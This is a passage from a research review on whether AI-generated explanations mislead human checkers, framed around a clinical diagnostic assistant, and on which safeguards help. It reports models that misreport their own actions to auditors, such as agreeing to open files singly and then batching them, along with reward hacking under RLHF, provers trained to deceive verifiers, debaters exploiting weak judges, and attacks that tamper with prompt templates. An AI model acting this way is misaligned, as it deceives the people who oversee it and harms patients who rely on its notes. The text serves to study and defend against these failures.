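While trying to build on this work, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll found problems in its code, which they report in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (2026). For the reading questions, the reward models received the question, the two options and the argument without the passage, so they could reward an argument for sounding right but could not check it. The language model received only the first few hundred tokens of each passage, and GPT-4o classified about 87% of these fragments as insufficient to settle the answer. The language model therefore had little chance of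 learning to answer correctly. In their rerun of the original set-up, it gave the same letter, either A or B, about 98% of the time.

They then repeated the training with the general reward, gave both models the full passages, switched to the newer Llama 3.1 8B and had it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas it had stayed at around 50% in the original.

This badly weakens the claim that standard training misleads people. When the reward model can see the evidence, being right seems to earn reward more easily than sounding right. But Chandna and colleagues had no human evaluators, so they can't rule out that wrong answers became more convincing even as they became rarer. In one further run, they kept the newer model but withheld the passages again. Accuracy stayed near chance, and they counted this as an absence of reward hacking because accuracy didn't fall as the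 reward rose. But Wen and colleagues' claim would still hold if approval rose while accuracy didn't, and nobody measured approval.

Wen and colleagues defended their design in a reply printed in *Do Language Models Really Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, an earlier version of the critique. They had withheld the passages to imitate people who don't have time to check a long document, and they pointed out that common training software cuts off long inputs. An appendix table in their paper lists the reward model's inputs without the passage, but the paper presents the set-up as standard and never discusses how the omission affects the result.

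The programming result is less affected. Roughly a third of the problem descriptions were cut off there too, but the reward came from running real tests. It used only two tests, which made it weak, but this was deliberate.

Chandna and colleagues accept that training on human approval can create an incentive to mislead. They say this has already happened in products trained on feedback from users rather than paid annotators. The physicians in the clinician cockpit are also users. If a company trained its system on which notes they sign, and never found out what was wrong with the patients, its reward would be about as disconnected from the truth as the one in the original experiment.

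### Newer models and other rewards

Training can also target persuasion directly. In *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models*, Cheng and You (2025) trained Llama 3.2 3B, a very small model, to move another language model's opinion towards a given position. The training made it significantly more persuasive, comparable to much larger models, and the gain carried over to readers it hadn't trained against, though all the readers were language models. Because persuasion was the stated goal, the experiment shows how easily a developer can train for it, but not how often ordinary training produces it by accident.

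Developers now also train models with rewards that a program can verify, such as whether the final answer to a maths problem is correct. Wen and colleagues similarly rewarded their models only for true correctness. Correctness rose, and people's approval of wrong outputs increased much less than before. However, the explanations for the reading questions were often so unconvincing that evaluators chose "unsure". Such a reward removes the incentive to make wrong answers look right, but it does not reward good explanations. It also requires a known answer, which may take weeks to arrive for a patient with chest pain.

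### Advisers with something to gain

*Truthful AI Advisors* (Hasani Balyani, Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues, 2026) put eight language models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5, in the position of the car adviser. Each model saw a number between 0 and 1 and a payoff rule that rewarded it if the receiver's estimate was too high by a set amount (the bias). It then sent the receiver a message. The study measured how much the messages revealed, from 0 (nothing) to 1 (everything), and compared this with the maximum that cheap-talk theory allows. The averages exclude one model that often broke the required format.

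| Bias | Ranges possible in theory | Information in theory | Information in the models' messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 7 | 0.53 | 0.96 |
| 0.04 | 4 | 0.33 | 0.91 |
| 0.08 | 3 | 0.22 | 0.85 |
| 0.12 | 2 | 0.18 | 0.82 |

The models typically added the bias to the true number and reported the sum. Hasani Balyani and colleagues point out that this gains the sender nothing, because the receiver can subtract the bias. Their receiver was a statistical program that had learned from many messages paired with the true numbers. A person who took the report literally would overestimate by the full bias. Even that person would do better than a perfectly rational buyer facing a strategic adviser. With a bias of 0.12, that person is always off by 0.12, while the buyer, who hears only "above 0.26" or "below 0.26", has a typical error of about 0.19.

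The models behaved almost the same whether the instructions told them to maximise their payoff or to be honest. But when the researchers told them how many ranges the theory allows, the models that reason before answering named a correct range in 20% to 99% of their messages, while the others almost never did. So some models can communicate strategically but don't do so without a hint. An operator could include such a hint in a model's standing instructions.

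A single number leaves little room for persuasion, but a note about chest pain can mislead through what it includes and leaves out. The benchmark didn't test that.

### What the text doesn't carry

Even a careful reader can't detect some distortions. *The Compliance Gap* (Shin, 2026) describes an auditor who tells an AI system to open fifty files one at a time. The system agrees, then processes them all in a single batch. Let y be the text the auditor reads and b what the system actually did. The best guess from the text is E[b | y], the average behaviour that goes with such a text. Neither a person nor a program can recover the remainder, b − E[b | y], from the text alone, because processing a signal can't add information about its source, a result in information theory called the data processing inequality.

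The theorem is correct, but it rules out less than Shin suggests. How much a reader can detect depends on how strongly the text correlates with the behaviour. If systems that skipped files also wrote vaguer summaries, a careful reader could often catch them.

Shin also ran experiments with six models. In 60 sessions with a plain instruction to read files individually, none of the models did so, although they agreed to in at least 90% of cases. Nine people then read only the text from 29 pairs of sessions and judged whether the system had followed instructions. Their majority verdict was wrong for all 15 sessions in which the system had followed them. Shin takes this as confirmation of the theorem. But with three possible verdicts, guessing would have been right about a third of the time, so a score of zero suggests that the raters strongly favored one of the wrong verdicts. Language models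 that judged the same texts were right 40% to 53% of the time on average, which suggests that the texts contained some information. A program that read the log of the system's actions was right at least 95% of the time.

The physician has the same problem when a note mentions a review of the patient's earlier ECGs, because the system could have written that sentence without opening the files.

### Which theory fits language models

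Hasani Balyani and colleagues argue for treating a language model's advice as cheap talk, because the model writes it after seeing the case and can't commit to a rule that outsiders could verify. Shin prefers to treat it as Bayesian persuasion, because training shapes the model's text in advance to win approval.

A deployed model resembles a sender bound by a rule. Its weights stay the same from one case to the next, so it can't change how it explains things to gain an advantage in a particular case. But Bayesian persuasion also requires a reader who knows the rule, and the physician doesn't know how many wrong diagnoses come with convincing notes. If the hospital tested the system on cases with known outcomes and published how often this happens, the theory would fit the developer quite well. Without those rates, neither theory describes the physician, who may be closer to the reader who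 accepts all 100 answers.

Neither theory predicts the exaggeration in the benchmark. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs*, by the economist Navin Kartik, models a sender who can say anything but is penalized more the further a statement is from the truth. Training a model to be honest might work like such a penalty, which could explain why the models exaggerated the number but didn't hide it. This is only a resemblance, since the models also revealed far more than their own payoffs justified.

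The company can also replace the model or rewrite its instructions without telling anyone, so its commitment is only partial. Frechette (2017) presented an experiment designed for such cases, in which the sender announces a rule and can then secretly revise it. The message comes from the announced rule only with probability ρ. The game is Bayesian persuasion when ρ is 1 and cheap talk when ρ is 0.

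In the example with 100 answers, the secret revision would be to make every explanation convincing. The reader still accepts convincing explanations as long as the overall share of wrong answers that get one is no more than two thirds:

ρs + (1 − ρ) ≤ 2/3

If ρ is one half, the sender can announce a rule that defends only a third of the wrong answers. Counting the revisions, the sender still defends two thirds of them, and the reader accepts 80 answers as before. The sender can keep compensating for revisions this way until ρ falls to one third, when the announced rule has to be completely honest. A hospital could then test the announced version, find that it never defends a wrong answer, and still have physicians sign 40 wrong diagnoses in every 100.

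## Which safeguards help people check an explanation

A hospital that has thoroughly tested a diagnostic system still can't know how it will explain its diagnoses later, because the supplier can change the model or its instructions. Physicians therefore need a way to check each explanation as it arrives. Researchers have tried adding sources to the explanation, putting an opposing argument beside it, having the reader decide before seeing it, and training models to write explanations that are easier to check. Cryptography can show where an explanation came from, but not whether it is correct.

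### Links and contradictions

Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, asked 308 people eight factual questions with two possible answers, such as whether more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil. They chose questions that fewer than half of pilot participants had answered correctly. Participants saw answers from "Theta", an invented assistant whose text the researchers had prepared with ChatGPT and Perplexity. Each answer came with an explanation, three clickable sources, both or neither, and each participant saw every combination once with a right answer and once with a wrong one. In the table, d′ and c are calculated from the published acceptance rates.

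| What came with the answer | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% | −0.33 | −0.61 |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | −0.17 | −0.86 |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 0.15 | −0.55 |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% | 0.10 | −0.79 |

The negative d′ values mean that people found wrong answers more convincing than right ones, as one would expect from questions chosen this way. Explanations mainly made people accept more answers of both kinds. Sources alone raised acceptance of right answers by 6 points and lowered acceptance of wrong ones by 10. When an explanation accompanied the sources, acceptance of wrong answers rose almost to the rate for answers shown with neither.

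Even the best of the four versions didn't help much. People who saw sources alone were right 52.6% of the time, and they would have scored 50% by accepting everything. One reason is that 189 of the 308 participants never opened a link. When Theta was wrong, people who opened at least one link were right 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for those who had links but opened none. People who open links are probably more careful anyway, so the links may explain only part of the difference. People spent about two minutes on a question when they opened a source and one minute when they didn't.

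The sources in this experiment were real, relevant and mostly accurate, even when Theta's answer was wrong, so a participant who clicked a link could find a page that contradicted the answer. Forty-five people wrote that they had followed the sources when the two disagreed. An attacker who can choose the links would leave out pages that contradict the answer.

Independent research doesn't always help either. In one of two experiments in *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025), participants read long answers by GPT-4 and could research them online. They became more confident in the answers, including the wrong ones.

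Three of Theta's 12 wrong explanations included information that contradicted its answer, although the researchers hadn't planned this. For the Brazil question, Theta answered yes and then gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, so Brazil's share was roughly half. People accepted 69.7% of the wrong answers with contradictory explanations and 83.3% of those with consistent ones. The lower rate comes from only three questions, which may have differed from the others in other ways.

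Software that highlights contradictions might help more readers notice them. But an attacker could remove this clue by proofreading, and a developer who trains a model to win approval may remove it by accident. This happened in the experiment by Wen and colleagues, where the trained model stopped arguing for both answers at once.

### Citations that few people open

A source can make an answer more convincing even if nobody opens the source. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) had 303 people ask a chatbot ten questions of their own and rate how trustworthy each answer was from 1 to 10. Each answer had zero, one or five citations. Some participants got citations to relevant web pages, while others got pages the system had found for someone else's questions.

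People trusted answers more when they had citations, and one citation raised trust as much as five. People checked the citations in fewer than 10% of the answers that had them, and checking meant only hovering over the citation number to see the web address. According to the paper's abstract, even random citations raised trust. The paper's direct comparison is less clear, because it covers only random citations that people had checked. Trust averaged 7.55 for those answers and 7.73 for answers without citations, a difference that could easily be chance. Random citations seem to stop raising trust once someone checks them, but people checked too rarely for this to protect them much.

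Evidence on whether users notice weak citations is mixed. In *Search Arena* (2025), a study of which answers people prefer from AI systems that search the web, a citation that supported the claim raised an answer's appeal by 0.29 on the statistical model's scale, and an irrelevant one by 0.27. The users in *SciArena* (2025), who compared answers based on scientific literature, clearly preferred citations that were relevant and supported the text. They may have been more used to reading references, or more interested in them. A hospital can't assume that its physicians will behave like the *SciArena* users at the end of a long shift.

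### Evidence for each claim

If a chatbot only lists links, the reader has to work out which sentence each source supports. *PaperTrail* (Martin-Boyle, Leckey and colleagues, 2026) describes an interface that splits the chatbot's answer and the underlying scientific papers into separate claims and matches them. The reader can then see which claims in the answer have no support and which claims in the papers the answer left out.

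Twenty-six researchers and engineers from NASA edited two texts of about 300 words drafted by a language model, one with PaperTrail and one with an ordinary interface that showed the source passages. With PaperTrail, their average trust in the model fell from 4.22 to 3.68 on a scale from 1 to 7. But they didn't rewrite more of the draft. Reliance, measured as the similarity between the draft and the edited text, didn't differ significantly (0.75 with PaperTrail and 0.73 without it). They also found PaperTrail harder to use.

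Martin-Boyle and colleagues conclude that people kept relying on the model to avoid a tiring task. That is plausible, since participants had about 20 minutes per text. But the study measured reliance by how few words people changed, regardless of errors. A researcher who checked every sentence, found them all correct and left them alone would get the highest possible reliance score, so the study can't show whether people overrelied on the draft. It also left out 12 of the 38 people who finished, some because they had rushed through without using the interface, even though such a tool would most need to reach readers like them.

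The matching software makes mistakes too. In tests on two collections of scientific text, it found 88% of the known claims in one and 62% in the other. When it misses a claim, the sentence gets no warning, so a reader might assume the claim was verified.

For the patient with chest pain, this kind of interface could confirm that the pain burns and that antacids help, because both facts are in the transcript. It could also show that the note omits the patient's smoking. It would have no basis for flagging the missing ECG, because a test that nobody has done doesn't appear in any source.

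### Arguments on both sides

If a note gives only the case for reflux, the physician has to think of the case for angina. A simple remedy is to give both. Palod and colleagues found that people accepted the fewest wrong answers when the explanation covered both sides, but their study was too small to show that two-sided explanations work better than the alternatives.

Recchia and colleagues tested the idea in their other experiment, with 192 people and difficult questions about law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. Everyone knew that the model was right most of the time, and its first guess was right on three of each person's four questions. All participants could question a chatbot, and half first read the model's arguments for both possible answers.

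Reading both arguments made people defer less to the model. Someone who began undecided would have given the model's guess a probability of about 74% after reading both arguments, and 83% without them. When the model was wrong, people who had read both arguments were more accurate, though Recchia and colleagues hadn't planned that analysis. They found no significant evidence that the arguments helped people tell the model's right guesses from its wrong ones. The arguments seem to have changed how readily people accepted guesses more than how well they judged them. Final accuracy was 73% with the arguments and 69% without them, and people would have scored 75% by accepting every guess.

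In a debate, each side can also answer the other. Irving and colleagues proposed debate in 2018 as a way for people to supervise AI systems that know more than they do, on the theory that it is harder to defend a lie than to expose one. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reviews the results since then. In 2024, Khan and colleagues found that debates between strong models helped weaker judges when the debaters could quote a text the judges couldn't see, and that more persuasive debaters led to more accurate verdicts. When judges heard from only one adviser, a stronger adviser made them less accurate, because they agreed with it more often whether it was right or wrong.

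Two later experiments tested debates on people with existing opinions. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) recruited 68 people, half of whom accepted the scientific mainstream on COVID-19 while the rest doubted it. Participants judged factual claims about the disease, then questioned either two instances of GPT-4o that argued opposite sides or a single instance that had to defend the right answer in about half the sessions and the wrong one in the rest. Accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% with debate, and went from 61.4% to 60.0% with a single instance. Most of debate's advantage came from people with mainstream views, who abandoned correct beliefs much more often when they heard only one side than when they heard both.

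This comparison is hard on the single adviser, because most AI products are right more than half the time. The published figures imply that people sided with the adviser in 84% of the sessions where it was right and 63% of those where it was wrong. If they behaved the same way with an adviser that was right in a share p of cases, their accuracy would match that of debate when

0.84p + 0.37(1 − p) = 0.70

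This gives a p of about 0.70. With a more reliable adviser, people would do better on average without the debate. But when the adviser is wrong, they would be right 37% of the time without a debate and 70% of the time after one. Debate is therefore most useful where a mistake would be very harmful, or where someone may be tampering with the explanations of wrong answers. Debate is also slow, at about 11 minutes per session.

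In the experiment by Carro and colleagues, people read debates between two instances of Claude Opus 4.5 about little-known scientific and technological developments. Their accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%, while a single adviser produced no improvement. The starting accuracy was below the 50% expected from guessing, so some of the rise could have come from people guessing again, and 57.6% of about 92 people is not clearly better than chance. Two other groups also judged a debate before discussing it. Across all three groups, accuracy rose from about 48% to 59%, which is better than chance, but two in five people still answered incorrectly.

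Combining several readers' verdicts, with more weight for confident ones, raised accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%. Discussion after the debate did not improve it further. A hospital could also try to save time by having a weaker model judge the debates, but those results were mixed. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4% but lowered Gemma 3 4B's from 72.3% to 47.5%.

Both experiments used the same model on each side, with the same instructions to win. An attacker who controls the software could have a deliberately weak debater argue for angina. The physician would see what looks like a fair debate and might trust the verdict more than a one-sided note.

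A critique takes less time. A second model reads the note and lists its faults, such as proposing reflux in a 58-year-old smoker who has not had an ECG. In 2022, Saunders and colleagues found that model-written critiques helped people find flaws in summaries that they would otherwise have missed. They also found, according to *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), that larger models write better critiques but produce work that is harder to critique, so it is unclear whether critics will keep up with the work they check. A model asked to find faults can also report faults in a sound note, and the physician then has to check the critique as well.

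### Deciding before seeing the answer

A hospital can also leave the note unchanged and have the physician write down a diagnosis from the transcript alone before reading the note. The system's answer then can't influence which symptoms the physician looks for, and any disagreement between the two diagnoses is obvious. Psychologists call such measures cognitive forcing functions. Medicine and aviation used them long before AI, for example in checklists and in rules that require a doctor to consider an alternative before settling on a diagnosis.

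In 2021, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested three designs, which required participants either to decide before seeing the AI's suggestion, to ask for it or to wait for it. Together, the designs reduced overreliance compared with ordinary explanations, but people gave the worst ratings to those that reduced it most. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) calls this a central difficulty in designing such tools, since too much friction can add mental effort and make people perform worse.

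Later results are less consistent. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites an experiment in which three forcing designs failed to reduce the influence of AI recommendations on 373 people judging the risk of violence by psychiatric patients, especially among people who don't enjoy effortful thinking. In another experiment, people saw only part of the AI's solution and had to finish it themselves. They accepted fewer wrong answers than people who saw no explanation, but showing the complete solution worked even better. This fits Fok and Weld's argument that explanations help when they make an answer easier to check.

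Committing to an answer before consulting an AI is clearly not enough on its own. In the experiments by Jones and colleagues, students answered every question before they spoke to the AI advisor, yet those whose advisor had previously been reliable still nearly always adopted its wrong answer. There was no comparison group that hadn't answered first, so it's unclear whether answering first made the students any harder to persuade.

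The method also needs a reader with some knowledge of the subject. A cardiologist's initial diagnosis is worth comparing with the system's, but a patient's guess may not be. Even a physician, when busy, can meet the software's requirement by typing the first diagnosis that comes to mind.

### Uncertainty and warnings

Many systems could show readers how likely an answer is to be wrong. Martin-Boyle and colleagues summarise several experiments in which people relied less on wrong answers when the system expressed uncertainty, or caught more errors when it highlighted doubtful passages. A simple warning that stays on the screen can also help. But marking individual uncertain words often slowed people down without reliably helping them accept right answers and reject wrong ones. When Cohen and colleagues added probabilities to answers on law school admission questions, accuracy didn't improve.

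The display can only be as good as the estimate behind it. In Mayne and colleagues' data, answers that models labelled high-confidence were right less often than those they labelled low-confidence. Before showing anyone the stated probabilities, a hospital would need to compare them with actual diagnoses.

A warning that appears on every note doesn't indicate which notes are wrong. It may prompt a physician to check more carefully. If it doesn't, it can only make them reject more notes, both correct and incorrect. Many physicians will stop reading it after a few weeks.

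An attacker can also persuade by expressing doubt. Acknowledging uncertainty was one of the seven modes of reasoning that Fan and colleagues used in their persuasive explanations. A note that calls reflux "likely, though not certain" sounds careful even if nobody has calculated the probability.

### Training models to be checkable

The safeguards so far work on explanations after a model has written them. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues at OpenAI tried in 2024 to train a model to write solutions that are easier to check, in *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*. They used primary-school maths problems and three roles:

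- A small model, the verifier, learned to predict whether a solution was correct.
- A larger model, the helpful prover, earned its reward by writing correct solutions that the verifier accepted.
- A sneaky prover earned its reward by writing wrong solutions that the verifier accepted.

The training ran in rounds, so each new verifier learned from the misleading solutions of earlier sneaky provers. As training went on, people working under time pressure became better at judging the helpful prover's solutions, even though the only verifier used in training was a program. Training a model only for correct answers had made its solutions harder to follow. Wen and colleagues saw something similar when they rewarded only correctness.

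One drawback of the method is that the helpful prover was somewhat less accurate than a model trained only to be correct. Another is that the verifier requires problems with known answers, which are plentiful in school maths but scarce in diagnosis. The training also produces a model that is good at deceiving people, who became worse at judging the sneaky prover's solutions as training progressed. Someone could substitute the sneaky prover for the helpful one to mount an effective adversarial explanation attack.

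Later work has focused on training models through debate. According to Carro and colleagues' review, debaters trained with a weaker model as judge became more accurate at maths but also learned to exploit the judge's weaknesses. In 2026, Kenton and colleagues reported the first evidence that debate training leads to less reward hacking than a standard method in which an AI model supplies the feedback. Kirchner and colleagues' test on people remains important because a weaker model's judgment may not predict a person's. In Carro and colleagues' experiments, debates that helped people often did not help weaker models.

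### Proof of where an explanation came from

Some attacks replace the explanation after the model has written it, and a digital signature can detect them. The supplier's server computes a short digest of the note, the diagnosis, the case and the model's version, and signs the digest with a secret key. The hospital checks the signature with the matching public key. If software between the server and the screen has changed even a single word, the check fails. The hospital can also keep the signed notes in a log that nobody can alter unnoticed, so investigators can later determine what the physician saw.

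A signature shows only that the supplier vouches for the note. To show that a particular model wrote it, the supplier can commit in advance to a fingerprint of the model's weights and attach a cryptographic proof that those weights produced this text from this input. Such proofs require far more computation than running the model. A secure chip that signs a record of the software it ran takes less computation, but then the hospital has to trust the chip and its manufacturer.

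At best, the proof establishes that

(ŷ, e) = M(x, s)

where M is the stated model, x is the case and s is the operator's instructions, with any random choices in the generation fixed. The right answer, y, doesn't appear in the equation, and neither does the physician's decision, y_h. A flawless proof can therefore accompany a persuasive defence of a wrong diagnosis.

Whether a signature exposes tampering depends on where the tampering happens. In Fan and colleagues' financial assistant example, a signature would expose the tampering in the middleware. In their clinical scenario, the tampered prompt templates make the model write the misleading note, and the server signs it as usual. In the earlier example with 100 cases, a hospital that detected tampering in middleware could recover the original notes and bring the reader's average back from 0.52 to 0.64. If the tampering happens in the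 templates, the signature is valid and the average stays at 0.52. A proof could help against template tampering only if it covered the instructions, s, and somebody at the hospital read them.

The check would also fail after a useful change, such as a filter removing a false citation, so the hospital would need to keep both versions and record who made the change. If the supplier signs a summary of a reasoning trace, the signature can't show what the summary left out.

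The log may be more valuable than the signature, because a hospital that keeps every note can compare the notes with later diagnoses and estimate how often wrong answers came with convincing explanations. Physicians can't learn this from any single note.

Software can also build an AI agent's approval screen from the action itself rather than from the agent's description of it. For an email, the screen would show the actual recipients. Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill (2026) demonstrate this approach in *Approve What, Exactly?* but point out that a person can still approve a harmful action that the screen shows accurately.

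### Three proposals that nobody has tested

Fan and colleagues propose three defences against adversarial explanation attacks, and they state plainly that they neither built nor tested any of them.

The first is to restrict how a system may phrase its explanations, for example by requiring step-by-step reasons with explicit limits on their certainty. This would rule out flattery and emotional appeals. But in their own experiment, neutral explanations that resembled expert communication were among the most convincing, so a sober template could push attackers towards a style that works well. In the clinical scenario, the template is also the part of the system that the attacker changes.

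They also propose checking every number and citation against a database and labelling it as verified or unverifiable. The system could then play down or block explanations with unverifiable claims. This would catch invented statistics like those in the experiment by Wen and colleagues. The check might miss the explanation that the epiglottis moves upward during swallowing, because the physiology textbook cited there is real. A "verified" label beside that textbook could make the wrong answer more convincing. All the facts in the note about reflux could pass the check too, since the pain does burn and antacids do help.

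Bańka and Chudziak (2026), in *Toward Explanatory Equilibrium*, tested a related idea on AI agents. One agent, a trader, proposed deals along with a few claims in a fixed format, such as whether the risk was within the limit. A second agent, a risk manager, checked some of these claims at random. If an undetected false claim gains the trader V and a detected one costs it L, and honest and false claims cost the same to write, lying doesn't pay when the chance of detection, p, satisfies

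p ≥ V / (V + L)

With a gain of 1 and a penalty of 4, catching one lie in five would be enough. In the experiment, the format let the risk manager approve acceptable deals close to the limit, and few bad deals got through even when checks were rare. Part of this result follows from the set-up, because the risk manager's rules required it to reject borderline deals that came without such claims. The calculation also assumes that someone can punish the liar. A hospital can penalise a supplier, but an outsider who tampers with the notes may never be identified.

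The third proposal is to adjust explanations to the risk. On hard questions, or in subjects where people are easily misled, the system would express more doubt, explain why it rejected the alternatives or show a warning. People could then focus their checking where it is most useful. This requires a reliable estimate of which cases are risky, and that estimate would be most likely to miss cases where the system is confidently wrong. If the same software writes the explanations and decides when to warn, an attacker who compromises it can also switch off the warnings.

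Fan and colleagues suggest first repeating their survey to compare explanations from a fixed template with unrestricted ones. The new survey would also need to fill gaps in the original, most importantly by adding a group that sees the same wrong answers with no explanation.
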